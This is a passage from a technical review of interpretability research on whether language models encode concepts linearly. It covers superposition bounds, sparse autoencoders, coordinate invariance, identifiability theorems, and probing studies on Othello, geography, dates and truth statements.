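A probe can satisfy this definition without using the hidden state. If only 1% of the passages were French, a probe with A = 0 that always answered "English" would be wrong on 1% of them and would pass. We should therefore compare a probe's error with the error of the best constant answer.

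Lee and colleagues also distinguish the formation of a representation from its use. The inequality concerns formation, which means that the feature has become readable from the hidden state. Use means that later computation depends on the feature. A successful readout establishes only formation, so to test use, researchers intervene on the hidden state, for instance by adding a vector or by replacing the state's component in some subspace with the component from another prompt. They then check whether the output changes as it should if the feature had changed.

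### Three concepts in a plane

If hidden states are sums of vectors that stand for concepts, they can hold more concepts than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. For example, three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can stand for "French", "cheerful" and "formal". The dot product of any two is −0.5. We read a concept by taking the dot product of the state with that concept's vector.

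| Active concepts | Readings (French, cheerful, formal) | After replacing negatives with zero |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| French | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and cheerful | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The unwanted −0.5 is called interference. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the interference completely when one concept is active. When two are active, they can still be identified, but their values are halved. When all three are active, the arrows cancel, and the state is the same as if no concept were active. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at once.

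Elhage, Hume and colleagues observed this trade-off in small networks that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept only the two most important ones and represented them at right angles. When each feature was rarely active, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU, superposition never helped. These experiments show that training can produce superposition, but the networks were tiny and their data artificial, so they don't show how much language models rely on it.

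### How many concepts fit?

In a space with thousands of dimensions, one can choose a huge number of directions that are almost perpendicular to each other. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculated how many features a state with d entries can hold if at most k features are active at once.

The hypothesis can be split into two claims. Linear representation means that the hidden state is a sum over m features, h = z₁**a**₁ + … + z_m**a**_m, where zᵢ is the value of feature i and **a**ᵢ is its vector. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector **p**ᵢ whose dot product with h is within ε of zᵢ. Accessibility matters because a neuron in the next layer begins by computing this kind of dot product.

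For both to hold, k² log m dimensions are enough, and about (k² / log k) · log(m/k) are necessary, up to constant factors that depend on ε. Because the number of features, m, appears only inside a logarithm, it can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Doubling the number of active features, k, however, requires almost four times as many dimensions.

Garg and colleagues prove that k² log m dimensions are enough by giving each feature a random vector with entries ±1/√d and using the same vector as its probe. With enough dimensions, all dot products between different vectors are below ε/k in size, so the interference from k active features adds up to less than ε.

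Proving the lower bound requires showing that no arrangement of vectors works when d is too small. The dot products between probes and representation vectors form an m-by-m matrix whose diagonal entries must be close to 1 but whose rank is at most d. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that if d is too small, any large enough group of features includes a pair that interfere by more than ε/k. By a result from graph theory, there are then enough such pairs that some probe receives interference of more than ε/k from each of at least 2k features. At least k of these features push the probe's reading in the same direction, so the error exceeds ε when those k are active together.

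Non-linear decoding needs far fewer dimensions, about k log(m/k), so doubling k only roughly doubles the number needed. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a signal from few measurements. Of all the combinations of strengths that would produce the observed state, the decoder picks the one with the smallest total size. In the triangle, if strengths can't be negative, this method recovers "French" and "cheerful" at exactly 1 each, while the linear readings were 0.5 each. So a state can be a sum of concept vectors and contain full information about every strength, even if linear probes can't read those strengths accurately.

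Adding a constant and a ReLU after the probe can remove weak interference, but it doesn't close this gap. Garg and colleagues prove that the lower bound still grows in the same way with k.

With the random construction, a state with 4,096 entries can hold 100,000 features with errors below 0.5, but this is guaranteed only if no more than about four features are active at a time, which is very few for a real text. The limit is this low because the guarantee covers the worst possible combination of features. When 20 features of strength 1 are active, the interference is typically only about 0.07, because positive and negative terms mostly cancel. A model that can tolerate rare errors could therefore have many more features active than the bounds suggest.

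The bounds also allow different features' representation vectors to be far from perpendicular to each other, as long as each is nearly perpendicular to the other features' probes. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case in which all the representation vectors point in almost the same direction and each is almost perpendicular to its own probe. This construction needs long vectors. If all the representation vectors and probes have length close to one, each feature's representation vector and probe must be nearly identical.

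Storing features is easier than computing with them. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) reviews explicit constructions for networks that compute in superposition. One, by Hänni and others, handles roughly d^1.5 features at each step, and another, by Adler and Shavit, approaches d². Both counts grow faster than d, but not exponentially.

### Searching for the vectors

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find the vectors in the sum. An encoder turns a hidden state h into a long list of strengths, often 16 to 64 times as long as h, and a decoder rebuilds the state from them:

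z = ReLU(E h + **e**), ĥ = **b** + z₁**d**₁ + z₂**d**₂ + …

Training adjusts the matrix E and all the vectors to minimise the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty keeps most strengths at zero. Researchers hope that, if hidden states are sums of a few concept vectors, the **d**'s will match those vectors. The method also assumes linear accessibility, because its encoder is a set of linear probes followed by a ReLU.

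In the best-known success, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they increased the feature's strength, the model brought up the bridge in its answers.

But an autoencoder can rebuild hidden states well with the wrong vectors. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial states with 100 entries by adding vectors from a known list of 3,200 feature vectors, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real text. Four types of autoencoder each captured about 71% of the variation in the states, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true vectors, nearly all for common features, and the fourth recovered 43%. This was a hard test, since 20 active features in 100 dimensions produce typical interference almost half as strong as a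 feature. Still, when all features were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9% of the vectors, while one of the others recovered 3 of the 3,200.

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random ones on real hidden states from Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. In one variant, each decoder vector had to stay within 37 degrees of its random starting direction, so "random" slightly overstates the restriction. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts.

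*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) collects further problems. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. Probes built on autoencoder features do worse than plain logistic regression on the hidden states. Steering with these features works less well than prompting or adding the average difference between two groups of hidden states.

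The size of the dictionary is another difficulty. An autoencoder at Anthropic with 13 million features had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Anthropic estimated that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found, most of them very rare. But a larger dictionary may miss simpler structure. Smith gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes with six vectors. A large enough autoencoder might instead learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle".

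These failures don't refute the idea that hidden states are sums of concept vectors. Korznikov and colleagues constructed their artificial states by adding concept vectors together, and most of the autoencoders still missed those vectors.

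## Which facts about hidden states survive an affine change of coordinates?

The numbers in a model's vectors are partly arbitrary, because one can change all of them without changing any prediction. Choose an invertible matrix A and a fixed vector b. Replace every token's row w in the output matrix by Aw + b, and every final hidden state h by A⁻ᵀh, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A with its rows and columns swapped. A token's logit becomes

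(Aw + b) · (A⁻ᵀh) = w · h + b · (A⁻ᵀh).

A and A⁻ᵀ cancel in the first term, which leaves the old logit. The second term is the same for every token, so the next-token probabilities don't change.

Some models also add a learned constant, called a bias, to each token's logit. In such a model, one can shift the hidden states too without changing the logits. Adding a fixed vector s to every state changes a token's logit by w · s, and subtracting w · s from the token's bias cancels this.

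For the tokens "king", "queen" and "table", let A have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and let b be zero:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Row for "king" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Row for "queen" | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Row for "table" | (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) |
| Hidden state | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Logits | 1, 2, −3 | 1, 2, −3 |
| Cosine of "king" and "queen" | 0 | 0.71 |

The cosine is the dot product divided by both lengths. "King" and "queen" were at right angles and are now 45 degrees apart, in a model that makes the same predictions. The training objective depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, so Park and colleagues see no obvious reason why ordinary angles between them should mean anything. (Gradient descent may still prefer some geometries to others.)

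### What stays and what changes

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu sort common measurements by which changes of coordinates preserve them. The table adapts their list, and each row also preserves everything in the rows above it.

| Change of coordinates | Facts that survive |
|---|---|
| Any invertible affine map | Rank, the dimension of a subspace, whether one subspace contains another, parallel differences, whether an affine probe can read a property |
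| Rotation, uniform scaling and shift | Angles, cosine similarities, principal components, nearest neighbours |
| Rotation and shift | Lengths, distances, the size of a steering vector, an autoencoder's reconstruction error |

Principal components are the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and rescaling the coordinates can change them. If we multiply the first entry of every hidden state by 1,000 and divide the first entry of every token's row by 1,000, the predictions stay the same, but the first principal component of the states now points almost exactly along the first entry.

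A property that can be read linearly from hidden states can still be read linearly after a change of coordinates. If p · h + c gives the property's value, then (Ap) · (A⁻ᵀh) + c gives the same number in the new coordinates. A trained probe can still do better in one set of coordinates than in another, because researchers often penalise large weights during training, and the size of a weight depends on the coordinates.

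Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model has only one set of vectors and that the angles between them are facts about the model. But such a fact may hold for only one training run, so anyone generalising from it has to show that it recurs in other runs.

### Probes and steering vectors

Subtracting the row for "king" from the row for "queen" gives the vector that measures the difference between their logits. This vector is (−1, 1) in the old coordinates and (0, 1) in the new ones. Suppose somebody steers the model by adding it to the hidden state. In the old coordinates, this lowers the logit of "king" by 1, raises that of "queen" by 1 and leaves that of "table" unchanged. In the new coordinates, it leaves the logit of "king" unchanged, raises that of "queen" by 1 and lowers that of "table" by 1. The same recipe therefore has different effects on the same model, depending on the coordinates.

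A steering vector has to change in the same way as the hidden states it is added to, so the old step (−1, 1) becomes A⁻ᵀ(−1, 1) = (−1, 2), which has the same effect on all three logits as before. A probe is instead multiplied by A, which keeps its dot product with the hidden state fixed. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning probes into steering vectors is consistent under every invertible change of coordinates, except the rule that always returns zero. Turning a probe into a steering vector requires choosing an inner product, which defines lengths and angles.

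### Where one reads

How freely one can change coordinates depends on the place in the network. An attention head uses its queries and keys only to compute their dot products, so multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every attention score the same. This makes the angle between two keys arbitrary, but it doesn't change the residual stream, so it is no reason to distrust angles there.

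Many current models rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text. The only coordinate changes that then preserve the model's function are rotations and rescalings of separate pairs of entries, but according to Yao and colleagues, these can still change lengths and cosines. Their example is KeyDiff, which saves memory by deleting stored keys based on their cosine similarities. KeyDiff could delete the keys of different tokens in two versions of a model that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues instead measure how much the attention scores would change, on average over actual queries, if one key replaced another. This measure doesn't depend on the coordinates.

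In the residual stream, layer normalisation removes much of the freedom to change coordinates, because most choices of A would change the standard deviation by which it divides. At the final hidden state, any invertible A is allowed, because one can always insert a multiplication by A⁻ᵀ just before the output step.

### When equal predictions force a match

Under certain conditions, two models with the same predictions can differ by at most a change of coordinates. Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Durk Kingma published the basic theorem in 2021, and Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues extended it in *All or None* (2024).

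Suppose two models have the same vocabulary, hidden states with d entries and identical next-token probabilities in every context. Suppose also that one of them is "diverse", meaning that its hidden states span all d dimensions and so do the differences between its token rows. Choose d of these differences, none of which is a combination of the others, and make them the rows of a matrix L. Then Lh is a list of d log-odds. The other model has the same log-odds, so Lh = L′h′, and therefore

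h = L⁻¹L′h′.

The matrix L⁻¹L′ is the same in every context, so a single linear map turns one model's hidden states into the other's. In the example, L has rows (−1, 1) and (−2, −1), and Lh is (1, −4), the log-odds of "queen" and of "table" against "king". The transformed model gives (1, −4) too.

Without diversity, the hidden states can differ by more than a change of coordinates. If they had a third entry and every token's row had a zero there, that entry would never affect a prediction, so it could be any function of the context. Marconato and colleagues prove that if two models make equal predictions, the parts of their vectors that contribute to the dot products are still linearly related, even if their hidden states have different sizes.

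The "all or none" theorem applies this to linear properties. Suppose a text is followed by the question "Is the text written in English?", and the part of the final hidden state after the question that determines the odds of "yes" to "no" is an affine function of the final hidden state before it. A linear probe on the earlier state can then recover the odds the model would give if asked. According to the theorem, if one model has this property, so does every model with the same predictions, provided the property involves only the parts of the vectors that affect predictions. This is because the other model's states are linear functions of the first model's, and an affine function of a linear function is affine.

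Whether two differences are parallel is also a fact about behaviour. In the part that affects predictions, the difference between the rows for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to that for "lucky" and "luckiest" exactly when the log-odds of one pair are a fixed multiple of the log-odds of the other in every possible context. Real models can meet this strict condition only approximately.

The theorem explains why a linear property found in one model might appear in others, but not why any model has that property in the first place. Its assumptions are also unrealistic, because real models often have different vocabularies and never make exactly the same predictions. The proof covers only the final hidden state. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes the corresponding question for earlier layers as an open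 problem.

Marconato and colleagues ask why researchers often see parallel differences in plots of the principal components, since equal predictions don't guarantee them. The parts of the vectors that don't affect predictions could vary enough to dominate the plot. In trained models they apparently don't, so either diversity holds or something about training keeps those parts small.

### Nearly equal predictions

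Researchers usually measure the gap between two models' predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-probability lost by using one model's predictions when the other's are correct. Nielsen and colleagues prove that this divergence can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to matching the two models' hidden states.

The construction places the token rows around a circle, with the hidden states of each context near the row of the token that should come next. Shuffling the tokens around the circle, along with their hidden states, gives a second model. Both models give the same token the highest probability in every context, but tokens that are neighbours in one may be far apart in the other. Lengthening all the rows makes both models more confident, so the unlikely tokens, on which their probabilities differ, contribute little to the divergence. In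 a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but a measure of linear similarity that equals 1 for a perfect match never rose above 0.001.

Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar shuffling of classes in two image classifiers with two-dimensional hidden states. One put trucks between cars and ships, and the other put them between cars and horses. Their test losses were almost the same, 1.19 and 1.18, but the divergence between their predictions was about 1.1. The difference in their hidden states is therefore less surprising than it would be if their predictions were nearly equal. Two dimensions also leave little room to put every pair of similar classes side by side. In other experiments, wider networks learned hidden states that were more similar to each other.

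Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) show in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that a stricter measure does give a guarantee. They subtract each model's average logit in each context, then take the root mean square distance between the two models' logits. If this distance is small, a linear map nearly turns one model's hidden states into the other's, although the guarantee weakens if the logits hardly vary in some direction. A small KL divergence also implies a small logit distance if every token's probability is always at least some τ, but the squared distance may be as large as 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

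This matters for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. In one of the 2026 experiments, the teacher classified pictures of birds and also encoded 33 attributes, such as crest colour, linearly. Students trained to minimise KL divergence from the teacher classified the birds well, but linear probes on their hidden states identified the attributes barely more often than chance. Probes on students trained to match the teacher's logits did much better, though one version was still 17 percentage points below the teacher. The logit-trained students also had lower KL divergence from the teacher, so part of their advantage may come from easier training. None of the experiments used language models.

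### An inner product from the vocabulary

Since predictions don't determine angles, Park and colleagues choose an inner product that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as gender and English-versus-French. They call any inner product with this property causal. Such an inner product has the form uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix.

To find M, they assume that among tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, the readings of independent concepts are uncorrelated. Knowing that a random word is French, for instance, tells us little about whether it refers to a woman. Let Cov be the covariance matrix of the token rows, which records how their entries vary together across the vocabulary, and let the columns of G be d independent concept vectors, scaled to length one under the new inner product. The assumption implies

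M⁻¹ = GGᵀ and GᵀCov⁻¹G = D,

where D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. These d entries are free. A symmetric matrix has d(d+1)/2 adjustable numbers, and making d concepts perpendicular fixes only d(d−1)/2 of them. The remaining numbers set the relative lengths of the concept vectors. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing them, so they set D to the identity matrix, which gives M = Cov⁻¹.

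M also converts readout vectors into steering vectors. In the earlier example, the rows were (0, 0) for "king", (1, 0) for "queen", (1, 1) for "roi" and (2, 1) for "reine". Cov has the rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has the rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Multiplying the gender readout (1, 0) by this inverse gives (4, −4), which has the same direction as (1, −1), the steering vector that changed gender without changing the language.

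In LLaMA-2, most of the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues tested were nearly perpendicular under this inner product. The exceptions formed groups, such as verb forms and pairs of languages. Capitalisation was also related to the language pairs that included English or German, which fits with German capitalising all nouns.

### Hierarchies and random categories

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. Each concept has its own vector. The inner product of the animal vector with a word's row should be a fixed positive number if the word names an animal and zero otherwise.

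Hierarchies then produce right angles between vectors. Changing "bird" to "fish" changes the kind of animal but not whether something is an animal, so the difference between the bird and fish vectors should be perpendicular to the animal vector. The vectors for a set of alternatives, such as bird, fish and mammal, form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three alternatives and a tetrahedron for four. More complex concepts form polytopes, shapes with flat sides, built from several simplices. Park and colleagues reported this geometry in Gemma and LLaMA-3 for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method requires single-token concepts, so it can't place "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player".

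The main objection concerns whitening, the change of coordinates that turns the causal inner product into an ordinary dot product. Whitening stretches and squeezes the space until the token rows vary equally in all directions. In the example with "king", "queen" and "table", the causal cosine of each pair is −0.5, both before and after the change by A, because whitening turns the three rows into an equilateral triangle. It does this to any three points that don't lie on a line, so the cosines give no information about how the three words are related.

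Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that much the same happens in real models. They ran the original code on meaningless categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus", and found similar right angles and simplices. They also found them using an output matrix of random numbers. Random directions in a space with 2,048 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2B's hidden states, typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. The measured cosines would have to be clearly closer to zero than that to count as evidence.

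Golechha and colleagues also object that words for joy scored near zero on the sadness axis, although joy and sadness are opposites. This objection is weaker, because in the framework of Park and colleagues the sadness vector should give zero for every word that isn't about sadness, including words for joy.

A reader's comment on the post raises a different problem, with the plots themselves. The words used to compute the animal axis include the mammals, so mammals are bound to score highly on it. The random categories have the same overlap, which would make the plots look right whatever the model had learned.

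The objection makes the right angles much weaker evidence. The groups of related concepts in LLaMA-2 are somewhat stronger evidence, but overlapping words may explain part of them. If French-to-German and French-to-Spanish start from the same French words, their vectors would have a cosine of 0.5 even if the vectors for all the words involved were perpendicular. Capitalisation in German is harder to explain this way.

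*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) gives better evidence that hierarchies affect the geometry of representations. Nava and Wyart found that the closer two words are in WordNet, the more often they occur near each other in text, relative to chance. Assuming that this co-occurrence depends only on distance in the hierarchy, they derived the principal components of word2vec embeddings, word vectors learned from such co-occurrences. For a small tree of organisms, the first component is roughly constant, the second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. With the curve they fitted, the split between plants and animals accounts for about 1.5 times as much variation as either finer split.

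Both word2vec and the output matrix of Gemma 2B showed this order, which would not be expected of a random matrix. But principal components depend on the coordinates, and another model could make the same predictions as Gemma without this pattern, so the result is about the vectors that training happened to produce. Nava and Wyart conclude that word statistics are enough to explain the hierarchy, without any special mechanism for it in the model.

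## What evidence is there that models encode concepts linearly?

Most of the evidence comes from studies that use linear probes. High probe scores are easy to get and to misread, so the strength of a study's evidence depends on its controls.

### How to run a probe

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, asked whether Llama-2, a family of open models, represents where places are. They ran names such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea" through the model and saved the hidden state at the last token of each name, for every layer. They then fitted a linear map from these states to latitude and longitude. If the rows of A are the hidden states and the rows of Y are the true coordinates, the map W minimises

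‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second penalises large weights. They then tested the map on names they had not used to fit it. The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

The probe has to be tested on new names because a hidden state in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 has 4,096 entries, so a probe fitted to 1,000 names could match almost any coordinates, including random ones. Researchers also shuffle the labels. If a probe still predicts shuffled labels on the test data, the training and test sets probably share something it can memorise, such as the same words. Another control is to probe a network with random weights. Its hidden states still contain some information about the input, so a probe can beat chance even though the network has learned nothing. To see whether a probe has picked up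 a general concept, researchers withhold a whole topic, such as one country, from the training data. To see whether the encoding is linear, they compare the probe with a non-linear one, usually a small network. If the non-linear probe does much better, the hidden states contain the information but not in linear form.

A newer control asks how much of the score the text itself gives away. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the coordinates of places from nothing but the letter sequences in their names, and got an R² of 0.61. A probe with an R² of 0.9 is therefore less impressive than it looks. Garg measures the share of the remaining distance that a probe covers,

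(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor is the text-only score. With a ceiling of 1, the probe in this example covers about 74%.

This control can undercut a striking result. In 2024, Chen and others trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the hidden states of Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg found that a classifier using only short word sequences from the same conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so the probes' accuracy doesn't show whether the model represents them.

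### Othello

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with eight layers and 512-entry hidden states on 20 million random games, each given as a list of moves with no information about the board. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When they removed all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the rate was still only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

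They then used probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29% for an untrained copy of the network. Non-linear probes were wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the untrained copy. The network clearly seemed to represent the board non-linearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model for a different feature: whether a disc belonged to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours").

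| Probe | Accuracy at the first layer probed | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The two linear probes differ so much because a disc's colour depends on both whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is. Let s be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is then black if s and t are equal, and white if they differ. If we plot the four combinations as points (s, t), the black cases are at two opposite corners of a square and the white cases are at the other two, so no straight line separates them. If we looked only at Black's turns, "mine" would mean "black", and a linear probe could read the colour too. Whether an encoding looks linear can therefore depend on which feature one probes for.

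This flexibility is also a weakness of the hypothesis. Whenever a linear probe fails, a defender can say that it tested for the wrong feature. Finding a better feature afterwards is less convincing than predicting it in advance, so the defender also needs independent evidence that the model uses the new feature.

Nanda and colleagues provided such evidence by adding the probe's vectors to the hidden states. They changed a disc's owner this way in 1,000 test positions and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had 0.10 errors on average, down from 2.72 without the intervention. When they erased a disc with the "empty" vector, the average fell from 2.73 errors to 0.02.

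The 99% accuracy is also well above a text-only baseline. Garg calculated this baseline by predicting the board from who placed each disc, ignoring later colour changes. This gives 80% accuracy for black and white and 81% for "mine" and "yours". The linear probe for black and white does worse than the baseline, while the one for "mine" and "yours" closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy.

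The board representation explains only part of what the model does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than the correct board state. The model may have a shortcut for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. It still uses the board representation to some extent, because interventions on it late in the game left only 0.112 errors on average.

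Later work found similar results in other networks. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe for "my piece" and "your piece" succeeds even on a single-layer model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method. But Othello has simple rules and an exactly defined state, unlike most subjects of ordinary text.

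### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark collected six datasets of 20,000 to 40,000 names or headlines each. These are the R² scores on test data, from hidden states 60% of the way through the network:

| Predicted property | Llama-2 7B, linear | Llama-2 70B, linear | Llama-2 70B, non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, world | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Location, United States | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
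| Location, New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Year of death, historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Release date, songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Publication date, news headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Larger models scored higher, and scores rose through the first half of the layers before levelling off. The non-linear probes were hardly any better than the linear ones, so a linear map can recover most of the information about these coordinates in the hidden states.

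This doesn't show that the model has a map of the world. It might have a separate direction for each country without encoding where countries are. A probe could then give each country's direction a weight equal to that country's average latitude, and it would predict a latitude near the centre of France for both Paris and Lyon. In that case, the probe would have learned the geography from its training labels.

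To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guesses would give an error of 0.5. For the 70B model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right place. For dates, leaving out a century raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. Gurnee and Tegmark call the geographical result weak evidence, because the model might have directions for larger regions that cross national borders.

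The probes clearly outperform the text-only floor on the maps of the world and the United States, but not on the map of New York City. For the two broader maps, Garg found that the probes cover 63 to 77% of the distance between the floor and perfect predictions. For New York City, the floor is 0.33, with a confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37, and even the 70B model's score of 0.359 lies within that interval. Many of the New York place names include a borough or a number, which helps to locate the places without any knowledge of the city.

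A model may represent other functions of location better than it represents latitude and longitude. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduces a probe that, instead of fixing the feature in advance, searches for smooth functions of the date or location that a linear map can predict from the hidden state. For release dates in Llama-2 7B, the most predictable function was close to the year itself. For places in the United States, the most predictable function was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude. Other functions picked out individual decades or states, though the ones for decades had an R² of only 0.34 to 0.44. So a linear probe for latitude can succeed even if latitude is one of many linearly readable quantities and not the clearest one. Modell also changed the release years that the model gave by adding vectors based on these functions,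 which suggests that the model uses at least some of this information.

### True and false statements

Truth is a harder case because true statements don't share an obvious subject or wording. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) collected simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", along with negated statements and translations of Spanish words.

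To decide where to probe, Marks and Tegmark, in "The Geometry of Truth", gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. They then replaced one hidden state at a time with the corresponding state from the same prompt about Toronto, which makes the statement true, and measured how far each replacement shifted the model's answer towards "TRUE". Replacing states at the end of the statement, including the one at the full stop, had a large effect, so they probed for truth there.

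A probe for truth might instead detect how predictable a text is. Among the statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. But among their negations the correlation was −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still predicts "France". A probe that detected only predictable text would therefore tend to get the negations wrong.

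Some of the strongest evidence that an ordinary language model encodes an abstract concept linearly comes from probes trained to tell true statements from false ones on one topic and tested on another. When the training and test statements were both number comparisons, Garg could tell true from false with 97 to 99% accuracy from the wording alone, so a good probe score there means little. But a text classifier trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations got 49%, which is no better than chance, while the published probes reached 97%. When both were trained on statements about cities and their negations and tested on negated translations, the text classifier got 50% and the probes 96 to 99%, so wording can't explain how well the probes transfer.

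But transfer depends on the model. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated into true and false along opposite directions, while in the 70B model they separated along a common one. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier shown that some truth probes fail on statements with "not". In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that such failures came more from the models than from the probes, and tested Llama models of increasing ability. They found good transfer to simple logical variations of a statement and weaker transfer to question-answering datasets. Their test for negations was lenient, though, since they counted any result better than chance as a success.

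Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, looked for the point at which transfer breaks down in four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their score is the AUROC, the probability that a random true statement gets a higher probe output than a random false one. Chance is 0.5, and 0 means that the probe gets the order exactly backwards. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers:

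| Training statements | Test statements | Layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city is in a country | A city is not in a country | 4–10 | about 0 |
| Sums with one operation | Facts about cities, including negations and pairs | 25 | 0.96 |
| Sums with two operations | Sums with three operations | 25 | below 0.65 |
| How many of two cities are in a country | How many of five cities are in a country | 25 | 0.57 |
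| How many of five cities are in a country | The same kind | 25 | 0.82 |

In the early layers, the probe seemed to detect something like an association between Paris and France, which appears in true statements without "not" and in false statements with it. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negations well. A study of only one layer could therefore conclude either that such probes handle negation or that they don't.

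The counting results suggest that no single truth direction works for all tasks. The hidden states contain linearly readable information about whether a count of five cities is right, but a probe trained on two-city statements misses nearly all of it. According to Poulis and colleagues, the model can judge the two-city statements by checking each city separately, without counting.

The failures in arithmetic are harder to interpret. The study did not check whether the model could do the sums. If it couldn't, its hidden states would not encode the correct verdict in any form. The study also used only linear probes, so it can't distinguish a non-linear encoding from missing information.

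The truth direction a probe finds can also depend on the wording of the prompt. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a fact about a city produced a truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. The angle between probes depends on the choice of coordinates, so it isn't conclusive on its own. But at some layers, probes trained without the question also performed much worse on prompts that included it, and their performance doesn't depend on the coordinates. A truth probe that works well on one set of prompts may therefore need retesting after a small change in wording.

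### Beliefs about a hidden process

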